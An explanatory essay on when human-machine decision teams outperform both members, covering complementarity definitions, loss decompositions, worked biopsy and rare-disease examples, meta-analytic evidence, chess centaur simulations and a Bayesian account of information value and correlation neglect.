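# Why human-machine teams can outperform either alone: information, errors, accuracy and learning as rival explanations

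## What it means for a team to beat both of its members

Human-machine complementarity occurs when a person and a machine, deciding together, do better than either would alone. A standard example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor has examined the patient and formed a view, and an algorithm has processed a scan and recommended yes or no. The doctor supervises the algorithm by making the final decision, and can overrule its recommendation.

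It is not obvious why a doctor and an algorithm together should ever beat the algorithm alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, the doctor risks replacing a better answer with a worse one each time they overrule it. Most explanations of how the team can still do better look at how accurate the two are, what information each has, and where each goes wrong. A more recent explanation, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023), looks at how the doctor learns about the machine.

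### The biopsy decision in numbers

The doctor's view is one signal, meaning a piece of evidence for or against the patient having cancer, and the algorithm's output is another. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a signal flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A doctor with 0.75 on both measures catches 75 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 25 of every 100 healthy patients. An algorithm with 0.9 on both catches 90 and wrongly flags 10.

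How much a flag should worry anyone also depends on the prevalence, p, which is the share of all cases in which acting is the right choice. Let p be 0.1, so that one patient in ten has cancer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of cancer after a flag from a signal with sensitivity α and specificity β:

P(cancer, given a flag) = pα / [pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)]

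If the algorithm flags a patient, the chance of cancer is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. The algorithm is right nine times in ten, but half the patients it flags are healthy because healthy patients are so much more numerous. A flag from the doctor alone brings the chance of cancer to only 0.25.

Two signals are easiest to combine using odds. Before any evidence, the odds of cancer are 1 to 9. The doctor's flag multiplies them by 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25) and the algorithm's flag multiplies them by 9, so two flags give odds of 27 to 9, a probability of 0.75. If only the algorithm flags the patient, the probability is 0.25. If only the doctor does, it is about 0.036. This multiplication assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's mistakes are independent of the algorithm's. The assumption is convenient but often false.

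Deciding whether to act requires an action threshold, r, as well as a probability. Acting is worthwhile when the probability is above r, and the choice of r sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a needless biopsy. At r = 0.5 the two mistakes count the same, and at r = 0.1 a miss counts nine times as much, since (1 − r)/r = 9. In the model of de Véricourt and Gurkan, the supervisor also acts when the updated probability reaches r, but does not know how good the machine is and so has to average over a better and a worse version of it.

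### Better than both

Write L_H, L_M and L_T for the average loss of the human alone, the machine alone and the team, where loss is whatever cost the chosen measure puts on mistakes. The team achieves complementarity when

L_T < min(L_H, L_M).

A team beats both of its members when it outperforms the better one. This is much harder than improving on the unaided human, but the two are easy to confuse because a hospital that introduces an algorithm naturally compares its doctors' performance with their performance a year earlier. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) therefore splits the definition into two conditions. A team that beats the human shows "human augmentation", and only a team that also beats the machine has what the paper calls synergy. In one of the clinical data sets it analyses, radiologists classifying knee lesions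 on MRI scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with a simulated AI system's advice. The system alone was right 80% of the time, so the hospital would have been more accurate using the system's answers unchanged.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that even a very unskilled human and a very inaccurate machine can achieve complementarity, if they do less badly together than either does alone. No one can observe complementarity at the moment of decision, because computing the losses requires the true answers. It describes past cases and may not hold for the next ones.

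### The gain on offer and the gain achieved

A team may fall short of complementarity because there was nothing to gain from combining the two judgments, or because there was much to gain and the team failed to achieve that gain. A yes-or-no definition cannot distinguish these cases. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the potential and the realised effect separately, and divide each into two parts.

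Their potential is the whole distance between the better member and perfection:

CP = min(L_H, L_M).

Suppose the machine is the better member overall, and let l_H, l_M and l_T be the losses on a single case. The inherent part of the potential is what the team would gain by taking the human's answer in exactly those cases where it is the better one. The collaborative part is the loss that would still remain, which only a joint answer better than both individual answers could remove:

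CP_inherent = average of max(0, l_M − l_H)

CP_collaborative = average of min(l_H, l_M)

For each case, the two parts sum to l_M, so overall they sum to CP. If the human is the better member, the subscripts in the inherent part swap.

The realised effect is the improvement that the team actually makes on its better member:

CE = min(L_H, L_M) − L_T.

Hemmer and colleagues define its two parts by listing the possible orderings of the three losses. With the machine as the better member, their lists reduce to

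CE_inherent = average of max(0, l_M − max(l_H, l_T))

CE_collaborative = average of [max(0, min(l_H, l_M) − l_T) − max(0, l_T − l_M)]

Because of the formula's last term, a case counts as negative collaboration whenever the team does worse on it than the machine would have done alone.

Their illustration has 25 cases. The machine gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including 5 that both get wrong. The machine is the more accurate of the two, so the potential for improvement is its 13 errors, made up of 8 that the human got right and 5 that neither could solve alone. The team makes 9 errors, so the realised effect is 4, or 31% of the potential. The team used the human's correct answer in 3 of the 8 cases, which gives an inherent effect of 3. It also solved 3 of the 5 cases that both had got wrong, but made errors in 2 that the machine had right, so the collaborative effect is 3 − 2 = 1.

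The same split can be applied to real data. Campagner and colleagues give counts for 288 judgments in which orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, first alone and then with an AI system's answer. The orthopaedists made 61 errors alone and 34 with assistance, while the system made 64. This is complementarity by a wide margin, since the team made 27 fewer errors than the orthopaedists alone, who were its better member. The formulas give an inherent effect of +38, from cases where the orthopaedists dropped a wrong answer for the system's right one. The collaborative effect is −11, because the final answer was right in 10 cases where both first answers had been wrong, but the orthopaedists abandoned a correct answer of their own in 21 cases. In 5 of those 21 cases they switched to the system's wrong answer, so "collaborative" is an odd name for part of this effect.

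Teams can also arrive at an answer neither member gave more naturally in some tasks than in others. If a doctor suspects a malignant tumour and the algorithm's output is "no cancer", the two may settle on "benign tumour". Two people estimating a house price can agree on a figure between their estimates. A yes-or-no decision has no third answer, so when both members are wrong they agree, and the team can be right only by rejecting the answer they share.

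Another problem with measuring potential against perfection is that perfection is usually out of reach. The human was right in 8 of the machine's 13 failures, but the team can use this only if something at the time distinguishes those 8 cases from the rest. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a lower benchmark, the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how all of these relate statistically to the truth, and chooses between the two recommendations as well as that knowledge allows. They call this decision-maker's gain over the better member alone the value of rational complementation. Complementarity potential is more useful when defined in a similar way, as the gain over the better member available from combining the two judgments as well as possible. It can then be zero even when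 both members make many mistakes and make them on different cases.

### Why the measure matters

So far "better" has meant fewer errors. Hemmer and colleagues note that precision, recall or a compound score could serve instead, and their formulas work with any loss function. The same team, making the same decisions, can show complementarity under one measure but not under another.

In the biopsy example, one possible rule is to operate only when both the doctor and the algorithm flag the patient. Campagner and colleagues call this Diagnostic Skepticism. The results below apply the rule to 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have cancer, using the numbers from above. Combined error is the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate.

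| Rule | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Raw accuracy | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 250 | 2,250 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 900 | 0.900 | 0.20 |
| Biopsy if both flag | 325 | 225 | 0.945 | 0.35 |
| Biopsy if either flags | 25 | 2,925 | 0.705 | 0.35 |
| Never biopsy | 1,000 | 0 | 0.900 | 1.00 |

The rule that requires both flags has a raw accuracy of 0.945, against 0.90 for the algorithm and 0.75 for the doctor, so it meets the definition of complementarity on that measure. But raw accuracy is a poor guide to biopsies, because never taking one also scores 0.90, the same as a good algorithm.

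Now set r = 0.1. The expected loss per patient is proportional to

p(1 − r) × miss rate + (1 − p)r × false-alarm rate,

and when r equals p the two weights are equal, so the loss is proportional to the combined error. The team's combined error is 0.35 and the algorithm's is 0.20. The team is now clearly worse than the algorithm it was beating a moment ago, although not one decision has changed.

The first two columns show that, compared with the algorithm alone, requiring both flags avoids 675 needless biopsies but misses 225 more cancers, or three biopsies avoided for each additional cancer missed. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than three needless biopsies should prefer the algorithm alone, and everyone else should prefer the team. The preference switches at a threshold of r = 0.25.

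The rule that needs only one flag finds 75 cancers that the algorithm misses but leads to 2,025 more needless biopsies, so it beats the algorithm only if a miss is worse than 27 needless biopsies, which means r below about 0.036. When r is between 0.036 and 0.25, the best use of the two answers is to follow the algorithm, so the complementarity potential is zero. Yet the algorithm makes 1,000 errors in the 10,000 cases, and the doctor has the right answer in 750 of them. Under Hemmer and colleagues' first definition, that is a large inherent potential, but at r = 0.1 nobody who sees only the two yes-or-no answers can realize any of it. Someone who also knew how sure the doctor was, or why, might be able to.

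Prevalence has a similar effect. If half the patients had cancer instead of a tenth, the raw accuracy of requiring both flags would fall to 0.825, below the algorithm's 0.90, even with the same doctor and algorithm.

For these reasons, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, include the payoff in the definition of the decision problem. In their toy example, getting caught in the rain is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella for nothing is a loss of 50, so the umbrella is worth taking once the chance of rain passes one third. They also object to scoring teams by accuracy after the fact without asking what anyone could have achieved with the information available at the time. Both points make published results hard to compare, because a report that a team "outperformed" its members means little unless the reader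 knows the loss function, how common the outcome was, and what information the decision-maker had.

### Four explanations and three questions

Pairing a person with a machine does not by itself improve performance. The literature review in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) relays the sensible demand that anyone who expects complementarity should identify its concrete source. The four main candidates are information, errors, accuracy and learning.

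According to the accuracy explanation, a team's gain depends on how accurate its two members are relative to each other. When a doctor and an algorithm disagree, a doctor who is nearly as accurate as the algorithm has a fair chance of being right, but a much weaker doctor will mostly replace good answers with bad ones. To establish accuracy as a separate explanation, researchers would have to show that the gain changes with the accuracy gap even when what each member knows and how much their errors overlap stay the same.

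According to the information explanation, each member has evidence that the other lacks. For example, the doctor knows the patient's history, and the algorithm draws on thousands of earlier scans. Supporting this explanation requires showing that one member's evidence helps predict the outcome even after accounting for the other's judgment, and that the team's gain shrinks when an experimenter removes that evidence.

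According to the error explanation, a team can beat both of its members because even equally accurate members can go wrong on different cases. The less their errors overlap, the more often one is right when the other is wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain and that the correlation between human and model errors plays a significant part. A supporter would have to show that the gain grows as the overlap falls with accuracies fixed, and that the supervisor can tell at the time which of the two is wrong. This explanation partly overlaps with the one about information, because Hemmer and colleagues trace differing errors to differences in information as well as in capability. Members who see the same scan can therefore still make different mistakes.

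The learning explanation comes from de Véricourt and Gurkan. Their supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if they act on the case, since a patient who never has a biopsy has no biopsy result. This verification bias can leave the supervisor permanently unsure whether the machine is better. Such a supervisor regularly overrules the machine but never ignores it altogether, so both judgments keep influencing the decisions. A defender of this explanation has to show that this behaviour produces a lower loss than either the machine or the human alone, not just that the doubt persists.

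These explanations are rivals only if they answer the same question, and it is not clear that they do. Accuracy, information and error overlap help explain why a gain is available at all (the team's complementarity potential), because they determine what the best possible combination of the two judgments could achieve. A separate question is why a particular team realises that gain, which experiments have rarely found teams doing. The answer depends partly on whom the supervisor follows and when, since a doctor who has excellent private information but always defers to the algorithm will realise none of the potential.

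A third question is why people keep overruling a machine, sometimes for years. A common answer is algorithm aversion, an inherent mistrust of machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary of de Véricourt and Gurkan's research, suggests instead that the setting in which people work can prevent them from ever learning whether the machine is better. That may well be right, but it would leave the other two questions open. A doctor who operates only when both flags are present overrules the algorithm in 900 of the 10,000 cases above. That habit makes the team better than the algorithm at r = 0.5 and worse at r = 0.1, though the doctor's reason for it could be the same at both values.

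## How much depends on who is more accurate

In the strong form of the accuracy explanation, the accuracy gap between human and machine decides whether the team outperforms both. It does if the human is more accurate than the machine or close to it, and it does worse than the machine alone if the machine is clearly more accurate. In a weaker form, the gap limits how much the team can gain but doesn't determine whether it gains anything. If the strong form were true, a hospital could test its doctors and its algorithm separately and know whether to pair them. Many experiments seem at first to support the strong form.

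### Gains where people were better, losses where AI was

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled three and a half years of experiments in a meta-analysis. They found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Those papers describe 106 experiments and yield 370 effect sizes. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

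On average the teams did worse than their better member, with g = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the humans alone, with g = 0.64. The picture changes when the results are split by who was better alone:

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Team against its better member | Team against the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Human | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

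The third column compares the team with whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, so it can look like the strong form in action even though the comparison changes between rows. Where the human was better, the last two columns both compare the team with the unaided human and so measure the same thing. (Their figures differ slightly because of the regression model. A separate model fitted to those 121 results gave 0.39 for both.) People gained more from the AI when it was better than they were, but not enough to catch up with it.

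Catching up is hard when the human makes the final decision, as in more than 95% of the systems in the sample. A person who accepts good advice only some of the time will usually end up somewhere between their own accuracy and the AI's, which is enough to explain the losses in the first row. Someone who follows worse advice at random should get worse, so the people behind the gains in the second row must have used the AI selectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That may be right, but a meta-analysis cannot test it.

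Whether the human or the AI was better alone is a moderator, meaning a feature of the experiments that is associated with larger or smaller effects. A moderator may not produce the effect itself, but only be associated with the mechanism that does. Nobody assigned experiments at random to have a better human or a better AI, so the two rows also differ in their tasks, participants and data. Some of those features were also associated with the results. Compared with their better member, teams working with purely numerical data averaged −1.08 and teams working with images averaged 0.07. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 studies, found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether they had been right. Vaccaro and colleagues also had not registered relative accuracy as a moderator in advance.

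Knowing whether the human or the AI was better leaves much of the variation in results unexplained. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation among results where the AI was better, and about 7% where the human was. The team outperformed both of its members in 140 of the 315 effect sizes based on decision accuracy.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, comes closer to isolating accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks, with the same interface and the same pool of participants. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The team beat both the AI and the people working alone only where people were more accurate than the AI,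 as the strong form predicts. But people may also notice things in a photograph of a bird that the AI misses, and have little to add about a hotel review. If so, different information would explain the results just as well.

### What it costs to listen to the weaker member

A simple model shows that the gap cannot decide the outcome by itself. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, sort cases into types and give the human and the algorithm a loss on each type. The team's loss is a weighted mix of the two, and the weight on the human, w, can differ from type to type. In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades they are off. Half the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2. Their three scenarios can stand for three hospitals:

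| Hospital | Doctors' loss (type 1 / type 2) | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctors | Team's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
| B | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

In every hospital, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Yet the team in hospital A does worse than both of its members, the team in B lands between them, and the team in C beats both. The doctors in A trust their own judgment on exactly the patients they assess badly. The doctors in B and C are equally good at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the algorithm, but in C the doctors and the algorithm differ more in which patients they assess well.

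The formula behind this is short. On a single case the team's loss is w·l_H + (1 − w)·l_M, so it improves on the algorithm by w(l_M − l_H). Averaging over all cases gives

L_M − L_T = Cov(w, l_M − l_H) − (L_H − L_M) × average of w.

The covariance is large when the team puts more weight on the human in the cases where the algorithm does comparatively badly. The other term is the accuracy gap multiplied by the average weight on the human, which is the accuracy the team loses by relying on its weaker member. The team outperforms its stronger member only if the covariance exceeds this loss. In hospital C, the covariance is 0.175 and the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which leaves a gain of 0.05. In hospital B, the loss is the same but the covariance is only 0.10, so the team does worse than its stronger member by 0.025.

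Several of Donahue and colleagues' impossibility results follow quickly. If w is the same in every case, or if neither member's loss varies by type, the covariance is zero and only the added loss from weighting the less accurate member remains. If the algorithm does at least as well as the human on every type, w(l_M − l_H) is never positive, so no choice of weights can improve on the algorithm alone. For example, a hospital whose algorithm is better than its doctors on every kind of patient cannot gain accuracy by letting them overrule it, even if the gap is small.

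In any team that outperforms both of its members, therefore, at least one type of patient does no better than with an unaided doctor. In hospital C, type 2 patients do worse, since the team is off by 0.46 grades and the doctors alone are off by 0.35.

All of this assumes that the team's loss on each type lies between its members' losses. That is reasonable when the team chooses between two yes-or-no answers, but not when it estimates house prices, because the average of a high and a low estimate can be closer to the true price than either.

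For yes-or-no decisions, the price of listening can be counted in cases. In the biopsy example, only the doctor is right about 750 of the 10,000 patients, and only the algorithm is right about 2,250. If all errors count equally, overruling pays only if the doctor does it at more than three times the rate among the 750 as among the 2,250. In general, the ratio between the two rates has to exceed

1 + (accuracy gap) / (share of cases where only the weaker member is right).

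With no gap in accuracy, any ability to tell the two groups apart is enough for a gain. A wider gap requires better judgment, but it does not by itself limit the gain. The most the team can gain is the better member's error rate, here 10%. Even a team with a doctor who is right only half the time could in principle gain that much, if the doctor were right whenever the algorithm was wrong. The weak form is therefore partly right, because a large gap makes a gain harder to achieve, but the possible gain can still be large.

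### Knowing who is better is not knowing when

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on fixed rules for combining two members' judgments without knowing where each goes wrong. Unless such a rule practically always follows the same member, it will in some situations get fewer yes-or-no answers right than the less accurate of the two. This holds even though the rule uses more than the members' overall accuracies. Each member states a probability for every case, and these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases a member rates at 80%, 80% turn out positive.

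Their proof method yields small examples like this one with 34 patients. The rule averages the two probabilities and predicts cancer if the average is above 0.5.

| Patients | Cancer? | Doctor | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | No | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

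The doctor and the algorithm are both calibrated. The doctor gives a probability of 0.4 to five patients, two of whom have cancer, and 0.8 to the other fifteen, twelve of whom do. The same is true of the algorithm, except that it gives 0.4 to five different patients. Each makes 5 errors alone. The averaging rule makes 6, because it predicts cancer for all twenty patients and six are healthy. Following whichever member is more confident leads to the same 6 errors.

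The two members are equally accurate overall, so comparing their accuracy doesn't help here. But anyone who had kept records of past pairs of answers would get all 34 patients right, because the patient is healthy whenever one member gives 0.4 and the other gives 0.8. The doctor's 0.8 is a good estimate on its own but a terrible one for someone who also knows that the algorithm gave 0.4.

Peng and colleagues identify one safe exception, which is to follow one member by default and let the other overrule it only when completely certain it is wrong. This works because a calibrated member who is completely certain cannot be wrong. Any other guarantee needs something extra, such as independent predictions or data on how the two members' answers relate to the truth. The theorem is only about guarantees, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails. It also assumes that performance is scored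 by counting right and wrong answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, plain averaging never does worse than the worse member.

### Less room as AI improves

A team can improve on its better member by at most that member's error rate, so the possible gain shrinks as AI gets better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to find out how much gain is still possible. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants, and put them to 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They left 300 factual questions out of the team analysis because the model already got 98% of them right.

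On the 952 questions held back for the final test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the improvement may well be due to chance.

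The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If that share holds for the test questions, choosing perfectly between the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The 19-point gap made this difficult because, by the ratio above, a rule could beat the model alone only if it chose the human answer at more than three times the rate when only the people were right as when only the model was. The model's confidence differed too little between its right and wrong answers to help much with this.

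Within the study, though, the gains were not larger where the gap in accuracy was smaller. On conversations in which an AI assistant might have a hidden agenda, people were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%), and the confidence rules gained nothing. On factual questions that call for a web search, the model led by 17 points, and the combination gained 1.6 points. Each of these differences comes down to a few questions, so they are weak evidence, but they do not fit the strong form.

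The gap also depends on the questions. On 122 test questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the people 35.2%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 53.3%. The best of the confidence rules reached 41.8%, although that gain was not statistically significant for majority answers. A model can therefore be far more accurate than people overall but roughly level with them on the questions where help would be most useful.

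Newer experiments with generative AI show the same average pattern as the older ones. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the literature and extract the data for a new meta-analysis, which covered 420 papers by October 2026. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. The teams' advantage over humans alone was again larger when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the researchers caution that their moderator analyses do not establish causes.

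Some teams do beat a capable model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o by itself. People also did better with the AI than alone on questions it could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5-mini was not the strongest model of its generation, so neither study shows how much people could add to the best models of late 2026.

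*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how team performance changes as the AI becomes more capable, assuming that people misuse some of its advice. Once the AI is strong enough, this misuse outweighs the human's contribution, and the AI does better alone. If the human's information overlaps heavily with the AI's, advice from a weak AI does more harm than good, so complementarity is possible only in a middle range of AI capability, which narrows as the overlap grows. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, which is a bad sign for teams with very capable AI.

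### A much weaker partner at the chessboard

Chess suggests that even a much weaker partner can contribute. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to humans, programs, and human-machine pairs. Pairs consistently ranked first, although chess programs were already stronger than any human.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such pairs. One member was Maia, a program that imitates human play at the level of a strong amateur, and the other was Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose one. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

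When the team members were similar in strength, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. Choosing between them at random scored in between. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team reached up to 0.50. A manager that had learned only which member to trust in which positions, without seeing their proposed moves, reached 0.54. An "oracle" that could play out each suggestion, knowing how the opponent would reply, reached 0.80.

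Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. At the smallest of three differences in strength, the team still beat its stronger member under both the engine and the trained manager. At the two larger differences, it didn't beat its stronger member under either, but it could still gain a lot under the oracle. The oracle chose the weaker player in only a small number of decisions, which had large consequences.

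The oracle's score probably overstates what a human partner would bring. Anyone who can see how a game will continue benefits from a choice between two reasonable moves, even if one comes from a player with no special insight. The players were also not human. Still, the practical managers failed in the way we would expect if listening to a weaker partner can do harm. As the gap between the players widened, choosing the weaker player at the wrong moment did more damage, and the few moves worth taking from it became harder to find.

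## When human and machine know different things

The case for listening to a weaker partner is clearest when they know something the stronger one doesn't. According to the information explanation, a team's advantage comes from such cases.

The standard example is the broken leg, from *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies. A clinician knows that the man has broken his leg, which the formula leaves out, and can safely predict that he will stay at home. The formula may be excellent on ordinary evenings, but broken legs are so rare that its data may not include one.

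Meehl did not intend the broken-leg case as a general licence to overrule formulas. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a broken leg is an objective fact, easy to establish and closely tied to staying at home, and he argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear evidence. The studies available in 1954 supported his caution, since the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of the roughly twenty comparisons. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of the 136 studies in a later meta-analysis favoured the clinicians. However, these studies compared clinicians with formulas, so they do not show how well clinicians would do if they saw the formula's answer and overruled it only for facts as clear as a broken leg.

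That clinician would have to be selective. Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the movies and 900 of them do. Ten of the other 100 have broken legs. A clinician who overrules the formula in those ten cases alone gets 910 right. If the clinician also overrules it in 50 more cases, on hunches unrelated to who stays at home, about 45 right answers become wrong and 5 wrong ones become right, which leaves 870 right. About a dozen such hunches would cancel the gain from correcting the ten broken-leg cases.

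### Seeing more and seeing differently

Two doctors may disagree because only one has seen the X-ray, or because both have seen it and read it differently. Hemmer and colleagues call the first information asymmetry and the second capability asymmetry. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish differences in access to information from differences in internal processing, such as a person's beliefs about cause and effect or a machine's sensitivity to small numerical differences.

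Past experience is hard to place in this division. Rastogi and colleagues count it as an input, because a doctor has a lifetime of varied experience and an algorithm has many examples of a single task. But a doctor's experience only helps with today's patient when the doctor uses it to interpret what the patient says. It is clearer to reserve "private information" for evidence about the current case that only one member has. An experimenter can provide or remove such evidence, but can't do the same with a doctor's years of practice.

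Many experiments give participants no chance to use private information. Rastogi and colleagues point out that some designs rule it out, and that others ask untrained people to do work that requires expertise. A hospital doctor talks to the patient, while a participant in an online experiment often sees the same few columns of data as the algorithm. This may partly explain why the average team in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did worse than its better member.

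### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the information explanation a mathematical form. Let H be the human's evidence and M the machine's signal. The value of a signal S is the most that it could reduce expected loss, if someone used it perfectly:

v(S) = (lowest expected loss without S) − (lowest expected loss with S).

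This value is never negative, because anyone can ignore a useless signal. For a person who receives advice, however, the relevant quantity is how much the machine's signal adds to what they already know:

v(M | H) = v(H, M) − v(H).

The paper calls this the marginal value of the machine's information. An algorithm that reads X-rays well may have a high value for a non-expert but almost none for a radiologist who has already noticed everything it detects. A better benchmark score does not necessarily make an algorithm more useful to its users, because it may have improved only at detecting what they already knew.

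A signal's marginal value can also be much larger than its value alone. In the paper's example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and they work from different evidence. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither the doctor nor the algorithm alone would lead to treatment, so neither signal has any value by itself. Among 100,000 people, never treating means missing all 100 who are sick. Treating those with two flags means missing 51 sick people and treating 10 healthy ones, or 61 errors instead of 100.

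These values assume perfect use. For a real person, the framework's central result is

L_H − L_T = v(M | H) − misuse penalty.

L_H is the human's loss when deciding alone, assuming they use their own evidence as well as possible, and L_T is the team's loss. The misuse penalty is the extra loss from deciding differently than an ideal user of both signals would. When the loss is squared error, the penalty equals the average squared distance between the actual and ideal decisions. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the human does worse with the advice than without it.

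This equation compares the team only with the unaided human. The same subtraction works for the machine:

L_M − L_T = v(H | M) − misuse penalty.

The complementarity potential is therefore the smaller of v(M | H) and v(H | M), and the team outperforms both members exactly when the misuse penalty is less than this potential. If either member's information adds nothing useful to the other's, the potential is zero.

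Both equations are true by definition, because the penalty is whatever the team loses compared with perfect use of the evidence. They are useful because they separate what the evidence makes possible from what people do with it. Making predictions with the framework also requires assumptions about how the evidence overlaps and how people misuse it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The framework studies one form of misuse, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a doctor suspects a tumour because of a shadow on a scan, and the algorithm flags the scan because of the same shadow. A doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident.

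In the rare-disease example, this mistake would lead to more errors than treating no one. If the algorithm's flags simply repeated the doctor's, a patient flagged by both would have a 6.5% chance of disease, but a doctor who thought the flags were independent would put it at 83% and treat the patient. Out of 100,000 people, the doctor would treat 70 who were sick and 999 who were healthy. The doctor would also miss 30 sick people, making 1,029 errors in total, compared with 100 if no one were treated.

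The human and the machine usually share some of their evidence, but not all of it. For example, the task might be to estimate a quantity such as a price, where each piece of evidence is an equally reliable, independent reading of the true value. In suitable units, the expected squared error is 1 with no evidence and 1/(1 + n) with n different pieces used perfectly. The human and the machine have three pieces each, so each has an error of 0.250 alone. The machine reports the average of its three readings, and the human combines that average with their own readings as if all six were different.

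| Pieces they share | Best possible error | Marginal value of the advice | Misuse penalty | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.265 |

Because the two members are equally well informed here, the marginal value equals the complementarity potential. Overlap reduces that potential, and correlation neglect prevents the team from realising all of what remains. With one shared piece of evidence, the team realises about 80% of the potential, and with two, about half. With three, the advice contains nothing new, and it makes the human's judgement worse by giving them too much confidence in evidence they already had.

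Even advice that contains new evidence can increase error. Suppose an expert has nine pieces of evidence and a machine has three, two of which the expert already has. The expert's error alone is 0.100. Perfect use of the machine's one new piece would reduce it to 0.091, but correlation neglect raises it to 0.101. The numbers are the same if the machine has the nine pieces and the human has the three, so the machine alone is slightly more accurate even though the human has evidence it lacks.

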